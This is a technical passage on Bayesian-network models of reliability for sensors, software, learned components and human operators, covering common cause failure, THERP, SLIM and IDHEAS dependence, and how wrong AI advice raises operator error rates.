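Sensors need the most care in a network that includes a person, because the machine and the person often rely on the same sensor. A sensor node with three states, "works", "failed and flagged" and "failed unnoticed", separates a fault that the operator knows about from one that misleads them. The same states are useful for a communication link that carries the reading to both the alarm and the display, because old data can be treated as current in both. Loss of a power supply shared by the alarm and the display is hard to miss, because it blanks the screen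 as well as silencing the alarm.

An automatic trip and a human operator often depend on the same final actuator. If the trip and the operator's button close the same valve, the network should contain one valve node with arrows to both outcomes. The valve may also go months without moving, so a fault can develop unnoticed. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They counted dangerous failures that automatic checks did not detect and that typically came to light only in a test or a real demand. They found 279 among 1,120 shutdown valves and 112 among 1,746 process transmitters, the sensors that measure level, pressure, temperature and flow. That is about four times as many per valve as per transmitter.

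Hidden failures matter most to the operator. An operator who doesn't know that a sensor has failed keeps trusting the display instead of checking a gauge on the vessel or stopping the process. Hidden failures also last longer, because nobody repairs a fault until someone notices it.

### Turning failure rates into probabilities

Handbooks give failure rates, usually per hour. OREDA collects such data from the offshore industry, and the Norwegian research institute SINTEF publishes the PDS handbook for safety equipment. The 2021 edition, *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment* by Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke, covers sensors, logic units and final elements such as valves, and draws on about 30,000 maintenance notifications. It also gives the share of failures that self-checks detect, the share that tests find, and uncertainty ranges for the rates. An analyst who uses these figures for an onshore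 chemical plant assumes that its equipment faces similar conditions and maintenance.

A network node needs a probability, and one common way to get it from a failure rate λ is to assume that the rate is constant and nobody repairs the part. The probability that the part has failed by time t is then 1 − exp(−λt). Portinale and Bobbio's processor has a failure rate of 0.000000482 per hour, so over 400,000 hours λt is 0.193 and the probability of failure is 0.175.

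The other formula is for a hidden fault in a part that technicians test every τ hours. The probability that the part has failed is zero just after a successful test, then grows almost linearly to about λτ just before the next one. The average over the interval is λτ/2, which is the part's PFD if a demand can come at any moment. For the same processor, tested once a year (8,760 hours), this gives 0.000000482 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0021.

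The two results differ by a factor of 83 because they describe different situations. The 0.175 is the chance that a processor has failed at some point in 46 years without repair, and the 0.0021 is the chance that a regularly tested processor is out of action when the plant needs it. If an analyst used one formula for the sensor and the other for the valve, the joint probability would not describe any real situation. Mixing the formulas would also mislead an investigator, because two identical parts could start with failure probabilities that differ by a factor of 83.

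At the same failure rate, if the processor's fault sets off a warning and technicians fix it within 24 hours, the processor is out of action for a fraction 0.000000482 × 24 = 0.000012 of the time. The hidden fault, which lasts half a year on average, puts it out of action for about 180 times as long.

The λτ/2 formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. If it finds only 90% of them and the rest remain until the plant replaces the processor after 20 years, the average probability of failure is 0.0061, nearly three times the value for a perfect test.

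### Common cause failure and the beta factor

Two transmitters of the same make, in the same pipework, can fail together if one technician calibrates both wrongly or the same deposit blocks both. The usual model for this, the beta factor, splits a part's failure rate λ into an independent share, (1 − β)λ, and a common cause share, βλ, for failures that disable all the similar parts at once. In the network, the common cause share becomes its own root node.

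Suppose two transmitters each develop hidden failures at a rate λ of one per million hours. Technicians test both on the same day once a year (the test interval τ), and either transmitter alone can protect the plant. Each has an average probability of failure on demand (PFD) of λτ/2, or 0.0044. If a fraction β of failures have a common cause, those failures disable both transmitters with an average probability of βλτ/2. Independent failures add ((1 − β)λτ)²/3, where the 3 comes from averaging the square of a steadily growing probability over the test interval.

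| Beta factor | Both failed when needed | About one demand in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.000026 | 39,000 |
| 6% | 0.00029 | 3,500 |
| 15% | 0.00068 | 1,500 |

Even in the first row, the result is a third higher than 0.0044 × 0.0044. Both transmitters are most likely to be dead near the end of the same test interval, so testing them on the same day itself makes their failures dependent. Staggering the tests would reduce this dependence.

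The 6% and 15% are real values for process transmitters. The first comes from the 2013 edition of the PDS handbook, and Hauge and colleagues suggest the second after reviewing the maintenance records. Their suggested values for other equipment were also at least twice the handbook's, including 12% instead of 5% for shutdown valves and 20% instead of 5% for fire dampers. They conclude that earlier calculations for duplicated safety systems may have been too optimistic. The figures are averages, and some installations had no common cause failures for certain types of equipment.

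At a beta of 15%, common causes account for 97% of the cases where both transmitters have failed. Adding a third identical transmitter would barely help, because in the model a common cause disables all of them. Using different makes of instrument, or a different technician for each calibration, would target the common causes instead.

The same effect weakens one of the remedies for the pressure vessel. Giving the operator a separate reading and ending the operator's reliance on the alarm cut the chance of a double failure from 0.0109 to 0.0010, assuming the second instrument never fails. If it fails 1% of the time, independently of the first, the chance is 0.0011. If the two instruments have a beta of 15%, the chance is 0.0022, because the operator's new reading sometimes fails for the same reason as the monitor's.

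### Software

Conventional software fails when an input or situation triggers a fault its developers left in it, and it fails again whenever the same conditions return. It does not wear out, so a yearly test does not reset its chance of failure, and λτ/2 does not apply. The useful quantity is the probability that a demand is one the software handles wrongly.

Fenton, Littlewood and colleagues (1997) described an early network for nuclear software in *Bayesian Belief Network Model for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Computer-based Systems*. It models how an independent safety assessor judges whether a system's specification is adequate, using evidence including documents, commercial pressure and the past reputation of the people involved. It does not try to estimate the chance of failure.

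Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory and the University of Pittsburgh went further and estimated a failure probability. Their method, BAHAMAS, traces software faults to human errors during development. *A Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Novel Reliability Analysis of Software* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it on a processor in a digital reactor trip system, which shuts a reactor down. The failure they study is the processor not sending a trip signal when the reactor needs one.

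The root nodes are human errors in writing the requirements and the code. For typical safety software, THERP gives probabilities of 0.0003 for a requirements error and 0.0023 for a coding error. The network's tables contain only zeros and ones, because any error is assumed to leave a fault. Adding up the errors across the processor's modules gives a 1.285% chance that typical software contains a fault.

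A fault causes a failure only in some situations, so the model uses a factor to convert the probability of a fault into the probability of a failure. Similar safety systems met 4,457 demands without a failure. Combining these records with a starting estimate from an international safety standard gives an average failure probability of 0.000204 per demand. Dividing this by a fault probability of 0.01285 gives a factor of 0.0159. For the processor in question, slightly lower error probabilities give a 1.179% chance of a fault, and multiplying by the factor gives a failure probability of 0.000187.

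The network has little influence on this result. The typical figure comes from the operating records and the starting estimate, and the analysis of human error lowers it by only 8%. Because there was no specific information about how the developers worked, the calculation assumes the same development process for the typical and the actual software. BAHAMAS is therefore better suited to comparing development processes than to establishing a failure rate, and its central assumption still needs validation, according to the paper.

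The common cause calculation is weaker. It uses a beta of 5%, which gives a probability of 0.0000094 that all the identical processors fail together. But a coding fault is present in every copy of the program, so if the copies receive the same signals, a situation that makes one fail will usually make them all fail. Beta would then be close to 1 and the probability about 20 times higher. *Redundancy-guided System-theoretic Hazard and Reliability Analysis* (Bao, Shorthill and Zhang, 2020) describes the standard defence, which is diversity, meaning a backup that uses a different technology or method.

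### Learned components

A learned component, such as an image classifier, also fails on particular inputs, but nobody can trace each failure to a line of code. An analyst has to measure its error rate on examples, and the result depends on the mix of examples. Suppose a leak-detection camera system misses 1% of leaks in ordinary conditions and 30% in steam. If steam is present for 2% of leaks, the system misses 1.6% overall. If a process change raises that share to 10%, the miss rate rises to 3.9%, although the system has not changed.

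In a network, the condition becomes a root node with an arrow to the learned component. The network can also be used to estimate the benefit of a second system. If that system is trained differently but has the same miss rates, and the two err independently within each condition, 0.19% of leaks get past both. Multiplying the overall miss rates ignores the shared condition and gives 0.025%, about an eighth as much. If an operator watches the same camera picture, the steam node also needs an arrow to the operator.

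### Automated driving and crewless ships

Recent network models of machines with learned components show how hard it is to find failure rates. In *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai and Kantarci (2025) built a fault tree for self-driving car collisions and converted it into a network. Its 29 basic events include sensor failures, objects that the perception software misses or misclassifies, late reactions to obstacles, brake failures and bad weather. They set the total failure rate at 100 FIT (100 failures per billion hours), which gives a collision probability of 0.001 over 10,000 hours without repair.

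They report that perception contributes 46 of the 100 FIT, more than any other subsystem. But they assigned the individual failure rates at random to meet the total budget, and no driving data support the split. The model has 18 events that can each cause a collision alone, all with rates between about 4 and 7 FIT, and eight of them are perception failures. Perception's share is therefore 46% mainly because it has 44% of the events. An analyst who listed eight kinds of brake failure and three kinds of perception failure would have found that brakes were the main danger.

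The budget is also an assumption. The 100 FIT target comes from a car safety standard that applies it to random hardware failures, and Dai and Kantarci extend it to software "notionally". Their network also does not use the main advantage of the method, which is representing dependent failures. In the network, sensor failures cause a collision only if all five types of sensor fail, and weather is a separate cause. Heavy fog can impair the camera and the lidar, a laser distance sensor, at the same time, but the network has no arrow from weather to the sensors. The network gives exactly the same probability as the fault tree because it contains the same assumptions.

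Luo and colleagues include links between hardware and software faults in their model of a small survey boat that works on a lake for 24 hours without human intervention. They trace how faults spread from sensors through seven software modules to the engine, brakes and rudder, then turn these paths into a dynamic Bayesian network with one-hour steps. The boat's probability of completing its mission is 0.759 with the links and 0.820 without them, so ignoring the links understates the chance of failure.

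The direction of this difference is credible, but its size depends on weak inputs. The hardware rates come from OREDA and other handbooks, while the conditional probabilities combine data with the judgement of three experts. The software figures have a more basic problem, because the paper lists them as failures per hour (0.134 for the decision-making software) and then uses them directly as probabilities. At a true rate of 0.134 per hour, that software would have a 96% chance of failing at least once in 24 hours. When Luo and colleagues vary the software figures by 30%, the mission's success probability ranges from 0.717 to 0.804, which is more than the difference between their two models.

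In both the driving and the ship models, each part either works or has failed, and neither model includes a person who might step in. To cover a supervised car or ship, an analyst would have to separate the failures a supervisor can notice from those they can't. Neither the offshore handbooks' failure rates nor the driving study's invented ones are split this way for perception software, so someone would have to measure the split.

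## How is human error modelled, and how does one error affect the next?

The operator in the vessel example missed 5% of pressure rises when the display and the alarm agreed, and 80% when both had failed. Real figures like these usually come from human reliability analysis. Most of its methods describe crews in nuclear power plants with conventional automation.

### From a task to a probability

THERP, the earliest full method, treats a job as a list of small steps. Swain and Guttmann (1980) published a draft of it as *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*. According to Hamza's *Causal Framework for Modeling Dependencies of Human Failure Events*, the analyst first studies the plant and its procedures and lists the points where a person could go wrong, for example by misreading a gauge or skipping a line. Each step has a basic error probability,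 which the analyst multiplies by a factor to account for conditions such as stress. The analyst then enters the results into the plant's accident model.

SPAR-H, which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC, is quicker to use. It has only two basic error probabilities, 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst rates conditions such as available time, stress and complexity, and multiplies the basic probability by a factor for each rating. In the NRC's step-by-step guidance, the analyst adjusts the result for earlier errors only after this calculation.

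The manuals for both methods review a great deal of psychology. But as Levine (2025) points out in *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, the calculations make no use of it, and the numbers do not rest on human reliability data. Newer methods put several links between the working conditions and the error:

| Link | Meaning | In the vessel example |
|---|---|---|
| Performance influencing factor (PIF) | a condition that makes errors more or less likely | many alarms sound at once |
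| Failure mechanism | what goes wrong in the person's thinking or movement | the operator's attention is elsewhere |
| Failure mode | the observable way in which a task fails | nobody responds to the pressure alarm |
| Human failure event | the failed objective | the relief valve stays shut |

In a Bayesian network, each link in the causal chain is a layer of nodes, with arrows running from the conditions towards the event. The middle layers help a plant choose how to prevent the error. For example, an operator may ignore an alarm because they are distracted or because they believe it is faulty. Fewer alarms would help with the distraction, while better maintenance or training would address the belief.

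### BN-SLIM: from ratings to a network

The success likelihood index method (SLIM) suits tasks with little data on past errors. Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues (1984) analysed its technical basis in *SLIM-MAUD*. Experts choose the PIFs for a task, give them weights that add up to 1, and rate each factor from 1 (worst) to 9 (best). The analyst then calculates:

index = weight₁ × rating₁ + weight₂ × rating₂ + …

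log₁₀(HEP) = a × index + b

Two tasks with known error probabilities fix the constants a and b.

Abrishami, Khakzad and colleagues (2020), in *BN-SLIM*, turned these formulas into a Bayesian network. Their first example has two factors, training with a weight of 0.8 and experience with a weight of 0.2. SLIM allows only one rating for each factor, but in the network each rating has a probability:

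| Rating | Training | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Arrows run from both factors to the index, and from the index to the error. The index's table contains only zeros and ones, because the ratings determine the index exactly. Abrishami and colleagues set the constants so that the HEP is 0.6 at an index of 1 and 0.001 at an index of 9. The network then gives an overall HEP of 0.244.

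Applying SLIM to the average ratings, 3.8 for training and 4.2 for experience, gives an index of 3.88 and an HEP of 0.060, a quarter of the network's figure. The estimate is lower because averaging leaves out the differences in training between operators. Those with the lowest training rating do the task 60% of the time but make 98% of the errors, because the HEP rises steeply as the index falls.

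The constants matter as much as the ratings. Abrishami and colleagues mention a marine study that set the HEP at 0.15 for an index of 1 and 0.00001 for an index of 9. With those values, the same network gives an HEP of 0.053. They consider how to choose the constants an open problem for both SLIM and BN-SLIM.

The network also links tasks that share factors. If one operator does two tasks, each with the weights and ratings above, the operator's training and experience are the same for both, so errors on the two tasks tend to occur together.

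| Outcome | Treating the tasks as independent | Same operator for both tasks |
|---|---|---|
| at least one error | 0.428 | 0.374 |
| errors in both tasks | 0.059 | 0.114 |

Assuming that errors are independent can therefore overstate or understate the risk, depending on what counts as failure. Abrishami and colleagues model three tasks in sequence, where any single error makes the operation fail, and find that ignoring the shared factors overstates the risk. When two human checks guard against the same hazard, an accident happens only if both fail, and ignoring the shared factors understates the risk by nearly half.

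The three-task example also shows how to find likely causes with the network. Training influences all three tasks, experience influences two, and fatigue has a weight of 0.85 in the last. If an error has occurred somewhere in the operation, the average rating drops from 5.00 to 3.06 for training, from 3.32 to 2.76 for experience, and from 5.00 to 4.60 for fatigue. The plant should look at training first because its rating drops the most.

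However, BN-SLIM does not include mechanisms or failure modes. It can show that poor training may have contributed to an error, but not whether the operator misread a display or turned the wrong valve.

### Failure modes in Phoenix and IDHEAS

Phoenix, a method from the University of Maryland, starts from 19 crew failure modes, which cover gathering information (such as a reading error), making decisions (such as misinterpreting a procedure) and acting (such as operating the wrong component). A diagram of the accident shows where human failure events could occur. For each event, the analyst draws a tree of the tasks the crew must get right, then a fault tree of the failure modes that could make each task fail. A Bayesian network connects the failure modes to the PIFs. The calculation runs from the network up to the event.

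The NRC's counterpart is IDHEAS, a family of methods that grew out of a 2006 request for a single agency-wide approach. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021) set out the common framework in *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)*. IDHEAS-ECA applies it to individual events, and IDHEAS-DEP covers dependence between errors. Wen's network for process plants takes its human factors from IDHEAS-DATA.

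An earlier version of IDHEAS, for reactors running at power, has 14 crew failure modes with a decision tree for each. Zwirglmaier, Straub and Groth (2017), in *Capturing cognitive causal paths in human reliability analysis with Bayesian network models*, work with the tree for misperceiving critical data. Some of its draft probabilities, which came from experts, are:

| Display and surroundings | Workload | Training | HEP |
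|---|---|---|---|
| poor | high | poor | 0.56 |
| poor | high | good | 0.011 |
| good | high | poor | 0.0057 |
| good | low | good | 0.000013 |

Poor training multiplies the human error probability (HEP) by about 50 when the display is poor and the workload is high. A method with one fixed multiplier for training could not represent how much this effect depends on the display and workload.

The decision tree works only if the analyst knows the state of all three factors. Zwirglmaier and colleagues turned it into a network by giving each factor its own probability: 0.84 for a poor display, 0.16 for high workload and 0.33 for poor training. With the paper's full table, these illustrative values give an HEP of 0.030. All three factors are bad in only 4.4% of cases, but those cases produce 82% of the errors, so an investigator who knows only that a crew misperceived the data should expect to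 find all three problems.

Phoenix has the same two advantages over table-based methods. The analyst can leave a factor uncertain and reason from an error back to its causes. Phoenix also benefits from using one network for all its failure modes. The same stress node affects the probability of a reading error and of operating the wrong valve, so evidence of stress in one task changes the estimate for the next.

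The network needs many probabilities because nine main PIFs influence every failure mode, and even with two states each, they have 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Zwirglmaier and colleagues note that the nine factors also have no arrows between them. Stress and poor teamwork are therefore independent in the network until the analyst enters evidence of an error, although each could easily cause the other.

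### Levels of dependence

THERP uses five levels of dependence to model how one error affects the next. If the first task fails, the level and the second task's basic error probability determine the probability that the second task also fails.

| Level | Formula | N = 0.01 | N = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | N | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.0595 | 0.0501 |
| moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.151 | 0.143 |
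| high | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The formulas are easier to understand as a mixture of two kinds of case. At the low level, the first error causes the second in one case out of 20, and in the other 19 the second task fails at its usual rate. The first error causes the second in one case out of seven at the moderate level and one out of two at the high level. The second operator at the fuel depot, who accepted half of the first one's mistakes, would be an example of high dependence.

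For reliable tasks, the level of dependence matters far more than N, so making the second task a hundred times more reliable barely changes its chance of failing after an earlier error. Hamza explains that THERP's developers chose the formulas to give about 5%, 15% and 50% for small values of N, because they judged dependent behaviour to be different in kind from independent behaviour. The levels therefore rest on judgement, and they leave large gaps. With N = 0.01, moving from independence to the lowest level of dependence multiplies the probability of failure by six. Herberger and Boring also criticise THERP for covering the range of possible dependence unevenly.

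The analyst chooses the level of dependence based on the situation. Two new colleagues with little confidence in each other may have low dependence, while an operator checking a supervisor's work may have high dependence, because people hesitate to question a superior. Dependence is complete if skipping one step makes all the later steps impossible. Later methods added worksheets and decision trees, which differ between methods. ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, has only the zero, high and complete levels. SPAR-H uses all of THERP's formulas but requires at least moderate dependence for the third error in a sequence and at least high dependence for the fourth.

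An assigned level doesn't identify the cause. "High dependence" might describe a crew that follows the same ambiguous procedure twice, or a crew too tired to check its work. Both produce 0.505 when N is 0.01. If the plant rewrites the procedure, the formula has no term for the change, so the analyst has to judge the level again. The plant also can't use the formula to compare a new procedure with a longer rest break, because it includes neither.

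Some analysts set a minimum for the joint probability of several errors in case they have missed a dependence between them. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) suggest that this minimum may originally have been intended as a prompt to look for overlooked links, but that users have often treated it as an absolute limit. The minimum makes the result more cautious but does not identify any missed link.

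### Naming the cause

In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, the analyst identifies why one error would affect a later action before quantifying the effect. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) distinguish three ways this can happen. The error can change the conditions for the later action, for example by using up time. The two actions can draw on the same limited resource, such as staff or water. Or they can depend on the same information and understanding, so that whatever misled the crew the first time misleads them again.

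The analyst first checks whether the two actions share a system, a crew, a location or a procedure, or happen close together in time. If none of these applies, the actions count as independent. They count as completely dependent if they use the same procedure, the procedure is likely to have caused the first error, and the crew has no chance to discover the problem between the two actions.

For everything in between, the analyst can use a quick screening table. Kichline, Xing and Chang (2022) reproduce part of it in *Dependency Analysis Using the Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, for actions on the same system. The impact value is 0.05 if the first error makes the situation partly unfamiliar or biases the crew's understanding, 0.1 if it does both, and 0.3 if it leaves the crew with a wrong picture of what is happening. The analyst combines this value with the second task's own error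 probability:

new HEP = 1 − (1 − N) × (1 − impact)

With N = 0.01, the results are 0.0595, 0.109 and 0.307. The first equals THERP's result for low dependence, because the two formulas are the same when the impact is 0.05. This method improves on THERP because the analyst must state a reason for the adjustment, which others can check, and can drop the adjustment if training or a separate cue breaks the link. A more detailed version of the analysis recalculates the HEP with worse PIFs instead of using these values.

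### Three types of dependence in a network

Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, use a Bayesian network to calculate how an earlier action affects a later one. They distinguish three types of dependence, which can occur together.

In sequential dependence, the outcome of the first action determines whether the second is needed. For example, a backup action may be needed only if the main one fails. If nothing else connects them, the second action keeps its usual HEP, and the chance that both fail is the product of the two HEPs. The plant's event tree already accounts for this kind of dependence.

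Static causal dependence comes from a shared factor that exists before either action. If two tasks use the same procedure, failure at the first is evidence that the procedure is confusing, but it does not cause failure at the second. The network raises the probability that the procedure is confusing, which raises the human error probability (HEP) of the second task. In dynamic causal dependence, the first error changes the conditions for the second task. A wrong diagnosis may leave the crew with less time and more stress. The network needs a second stress node for the later time, with an arrow into it from the first error.

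Hamza objected in 2024 that linked networks usually treat PIFs as fixed conditions that an error cannot affect. The dynamic type can in principle model that effect, but Cheng and colleagues work out only a static example.

### The relief-valve example

In the example, a nuclear plant has lost all its AC power. About ten minutes later, three operators go to open the main steam relief valves by hand, which takes about 128 turns. They have to follow the right procedure, then operate the right valves. In the Phoenix analysis, following the procedure can fail in three ways, including a miscommunication within the team. Operating the valves can fail if someone turns the wrong component. Two performance-influencing factors (PIFs), stress and team effectiveness, affect both tasks.

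The paper uses a questionnaire to estimate the probabilities of poor team effectiveness (0.438) and high stress (0.333). The probability of a miscommunication depends on both.

| Stress | Team effectiveness | Chance of miscommunication |
|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | 0.000198 |
| normal | poor | 0.008806 |
| high | normal | 0.026893 |
| high | poor | 0.035271 |

Weighting the four rows by how often each combination occurs gives a 0.0128 chance of miscommunication, so the team communicates successfully with probability 0.987. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of poor team effectiveness after a success. It is the probability of poor effectiveness and success together, 0.430, divided by the probability of success:

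0.430 / 0.987 = 0.436

Cheng and colleagues divide by 1 instead of by the probability of success, 0.987, because they reason that the success has already happened. Their results are therefore still multiplied by 0.987, and the updated probabilities of good and poor team effectiveness add up to 0.987 instead of 1. The table gives the corrected values, and the updated probabilities if a miscommunication had occurred instead.

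| Factor | Before the task | After success, as printed | After success, corrected | After a miscommunication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| poor team effectiveness | 0.438 | 0.430 | 0.436 | 0.60 |
| high stress | 0.333 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.79 |

Cheng and colleagues report that the success lowers the HEP for turning the wrong component from 0.000457 to 0.000447, a reduction of 2.1%. With the corrected values, the reduction would be roughly 0.6% to 1.3%. A more exact figure is not possible because the paper does not include the table for the second task.

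A miscommunication carries far more information than a success because it is rare. The updated probabilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must average to the original one. For stress, 0.987 × 0.327 + 0.013 × 0.79 = 0.333. Because the team communicates successfully 98.7% of the time, a success can change the estimate only slightly, while a miscommunication can change it a lot. Kichline and colleagues note that current practice gives no credit for an earlier success, but in this example that credit would barely change the estimate.

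THERP assumes that a correct action ends the dependence between errors, and IDHEAS-DEP does not examine a pair of errors if a relevant success came between them. The same table can test this rule. Suppose the team has to pass on several messages under the same conditions. The chance of a miscommunication is normally 0.0128, but it rises to 0.0265 after a first miscommunication. If the team then gets one message right, the chance on the next is still 0.0264, because one success is much weaker evidence about stress and teamwork than one failure. The network therefore supports the rule only if the success changes the conditions, for example by correcting a misunderstanding.

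The shared factors also raise the probability of a second error much less than THERP's dependence levels do. For a task with a basic probability of 0.0128, even low dependence gives 0.062, more than twice the network's 0.0265. Adding dynamic dependence hardly narrows the gap. If a miscommunication always left the team highly stressed, the probability of another would be 0.032. No evidence about these two factors could raise it above 0.035, the largest value in the table.

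Either THERP's low dependence level is too pessimistic for this pair of tasks, or the network leaves out a stronger connection. That connection could be a misdiagnosis of the accident, which a network containing only stress and teamwork cannot represent. A calm and well-coordinated crew that has misdiagnosed the problem will keep choosing the wrong actions, and IDHEAS-DEP reserves its highest screening value for that situation.

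### Models built from psychology and simulator data

Zwirglmaier and colleagues addressed this problem by adding psychological findings about perception to their network for misperceived data. They found three paths to the error. A very poor display can degrade the information itself. High workload and bad priorities can draw attention away from the information. The crew may also see what experience has led it to expect rather than what the display shows. Training affects the error through both attention and expectations.

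The full network has too many tables for experts to fill, so an algorithm removes the psychological nodes while preserving the relationships among the remaining ones. The smaller network is about as easy to fill as the original decision tree. It also revealed a direct effect of how the crew sets its priorities, which the tree lacked. Analysts can keep the full network as a record of why each arrow is there.

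Simulator data can then correct the experts' probabilities. Suppose experts put an error probability at 0.1, with confidence equivalent to having observed 20 attempts, two of them failures. If crews in a simulator fail 4 times in 25, the new estimate is (2 + 4) / (20 + 25) = 0.133. If the experts' confidence were equivalent to 500 attempts, the new estimate would be only 0.103. Zwirglmaier and colleagues demonstrated the procedure with artificial data. Real data will help most where errors are common. For the best conditions in their table, the error probability is 0.000013, so crews would need about 77,000 simulator attempts to produce one failure on average.

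Levine, Al-Douri and Groth (2024), in *Causal Pathways Leading to Decision and Action Human Failure Events*, extended this approach to Phoenix's failure modes for decisions and actions. They had already built a network for failures in gathering information. Each arrow is based on psychological research or on the definitions of the nodes it connects. The decision network has five failure mechanisms: misjudged severity, lack of skill, bias, wrong priorities and a poor mental model, meaning a wrong understanding of the plant's state. A poor mental model influences six of the eight decision failure modes, more than any other mechanism.

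In these networks, an error at one stage can also lead to errors at the next. A node for failed information gathering has arrows to a wrong diagnosis and to a delayed decision, and a node for a failed decision has similar arrows to action errors. One misreading can therefore lead to two or more errors even when stress and teamwork are normal. The relief-valve network cannot represent this.

Some arrows in the network overstate how much one factor affects another. Levine and colleagues treat poor procedures as certain to cause misinterpretation, because a crew is almost certain to misread a badly written one. An analyst would then have to reserve "poor" for procedures that nobody could follow. In the relief-valve example, procedures have a 0.111 probability of being degraded, so under this rule the crew would misinterpret them at least 11% of the time.

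In the 2025 dissertation, Levine filled in the probabilities for all three networks, mainly from SACADA, a database of crew performance in nuclear training simulators. Where SACADA had gaps, Levine used IDHEAS-DATA, published research and older methods. One of the tables for actions uses a SPAR-H multiplier, although Levine criticises SPAR-H's multipliers for their lack of data. Levine also compared the networks' results with operating experience from German plants and with simulator studies.

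The decision and action networks include a node for the quality of the human-system interface, which covers a confusing or badly designed display. Neither network has a node for an automated system that gives the crew wrong advice.

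## How does an AI failure change the chance of human error?

A network of human and AI failures needs a node for the AI's output, usually with an arrow to the operator's node. The operator's probability table then needs at least the chance that the operator is wrong when the AI is right and the chance that the operator is wrong when the AI is wrong. If the two were equal, an AI failure would not change the chance of human error, and the analyst could delete the arrow.

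Human error can be much more likely when the AI is wrong than when it is right. Endoscopists who diagnosed bowel lesions with a real AI tool made the wrong final decision in about 3% of cases where the AI was right and about 65% of cases where it was wrong. Overall, 19.8% of their final decisions were wrong, including 2.4% where an endoscopist kept a wrong diagnosis against correct advice. The remaining 17.4% were cases where the AI was wrong too, assuming hardly anyone gave up a correct diagnosis that the AI shared. The AI was wrong in 27% of cases, so the two error rates are 2.4 / 73 and 17.4 / 27.

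| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis wrong, before seeing the AI's answer | 14% | 48% |
| Final decision wrong | 3% | 65% |

The gap in the first row comes from lesions that are hard for both people and software. A network can represent this with a "difficult lesion" node that has arrows to both AI failure and human error. The second row adds the effect of the AI's advice. Correct advice removed about three quarters of the errors the endoscopists would otherwise have made, while wrong advice raised their error rate by about a third.

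### The routes and their arrows

Sometimes the operator and the AI monitor read the same bad data, as when the pressure vessel's sensor is dead. The network then needs an arrow from the sensor to each of them but none between them, because the operator would do just as badly without the monitor.

People can also stop looking for a problem, and so fail to act, because the system flagged nothing. Researchers call this an omission error. An arrow from the monitor to the operator represents this effect in the network. It is why the vessel's operator misses 30% of pressure rises instead of 5% when the display is right but the alarm is silent. The size of the effect depends on how reliable the machine has been. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation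 whose accuracy varied. An analyst who lowers the monitor's failure probability may therefore also have to raise the operator's probability of error when the monitor fails.

If the machine gives wrong advice and the person follows it, the result is a commission error. The arrow from the machine's node to the operator's stays the same, but the machine's node needs a third state to separate "wrong" from "silent", because a monitor that wrongly reports normal pressure gives the operator a reason not to check and a silent one doesn't. The operator's probability table also has to cover cases where the operator rejects correct advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

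An AI failure can also give the operator extra work and little time to do it. In the network, arrows represent this effect by running from the AI's node to nodes for workload and available time, and from those to the operator's node. If the analyst also draws a direct arrow from the AI to the operator, the experts who fill in the operator's probability table must leave the extra workload out of the direct effect, or the network will count it twice.

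Long reliance on the AI can also gradually make human error more likely. An operator who rarely controls the process by hand may lose track of its state and, over the years, lose the skill to control it. In the network, the path to human error starts from the operator's past reliance on the AI, not from the current failure, and runs through nodes for situation awareness and skill. These losses have little effect while the AI works, so nobody may notice them until it fails.

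People can also show correlation neglect, which means treating the machine's output as independent evidence when it rests on the same data as their own. Suppose the vessel's operator thinks there is a 10% chance of a pressure rise, but the display looks normal. During a rise, the display looks normal only if the sensor is dead, which has a probability of 1%. If neither the display nor the alarm ever reports a false rise, the normal display lowers the chance of a rise to about one in 900. The silent alarm should barely change this, because a dead sensor nearly always silences the alarm as well. But an operator who counts the silence as independent confirmation multiplies by the monitor's overall miss rate of 0.0198 and gets one in 45,000, which is 50 times too low. The network can represent this effect without a new arrow, through a higher probability of operator error in the row where the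 sensor is dead and the monitor is silent.

A person and a machine can give opposing commands even when neither has broken down. In 1994, the first officer of China Airlines Flight 140 accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing while approaching Nagoya. The crew still tried to land, pushing the nose down while the autopilot trimmed it up, and the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

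A network represents a conflict between the person's command and the machine's with a node for the final command, which has arrows from both. The node's table sets which command has priority. Suppose the operator correctly orders the relief valve open in 94% of pressure rises, and on 5% of those occasions the vessel's controller orders it shut to keep product in. If the controller has priority, it overrides a correct order in 0.94 × 0.05 = 4.7% of pressure rises, nearly as many as the 6% that the operator misses. A fault tree that lists only broken parts and human errors would omit this risk.

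### Dividing by the right trials

Experiments on automation bias often count how many times people followed wrong advice and divide by all trials, including those where the AI was right. If the AI were wrong half as often, this rate would halve even if people trusted it just as much. For the operator's table, the count should be divided by only the trials with wrong advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a real AI system, which was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that direct DNA sequencing needs. In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, or about 7%, an expert who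 had been right the first time gave an estimate on the wrong side, as the AI did. In 29 assessments, correct AI advice led an expert to correct a wrong judgement.
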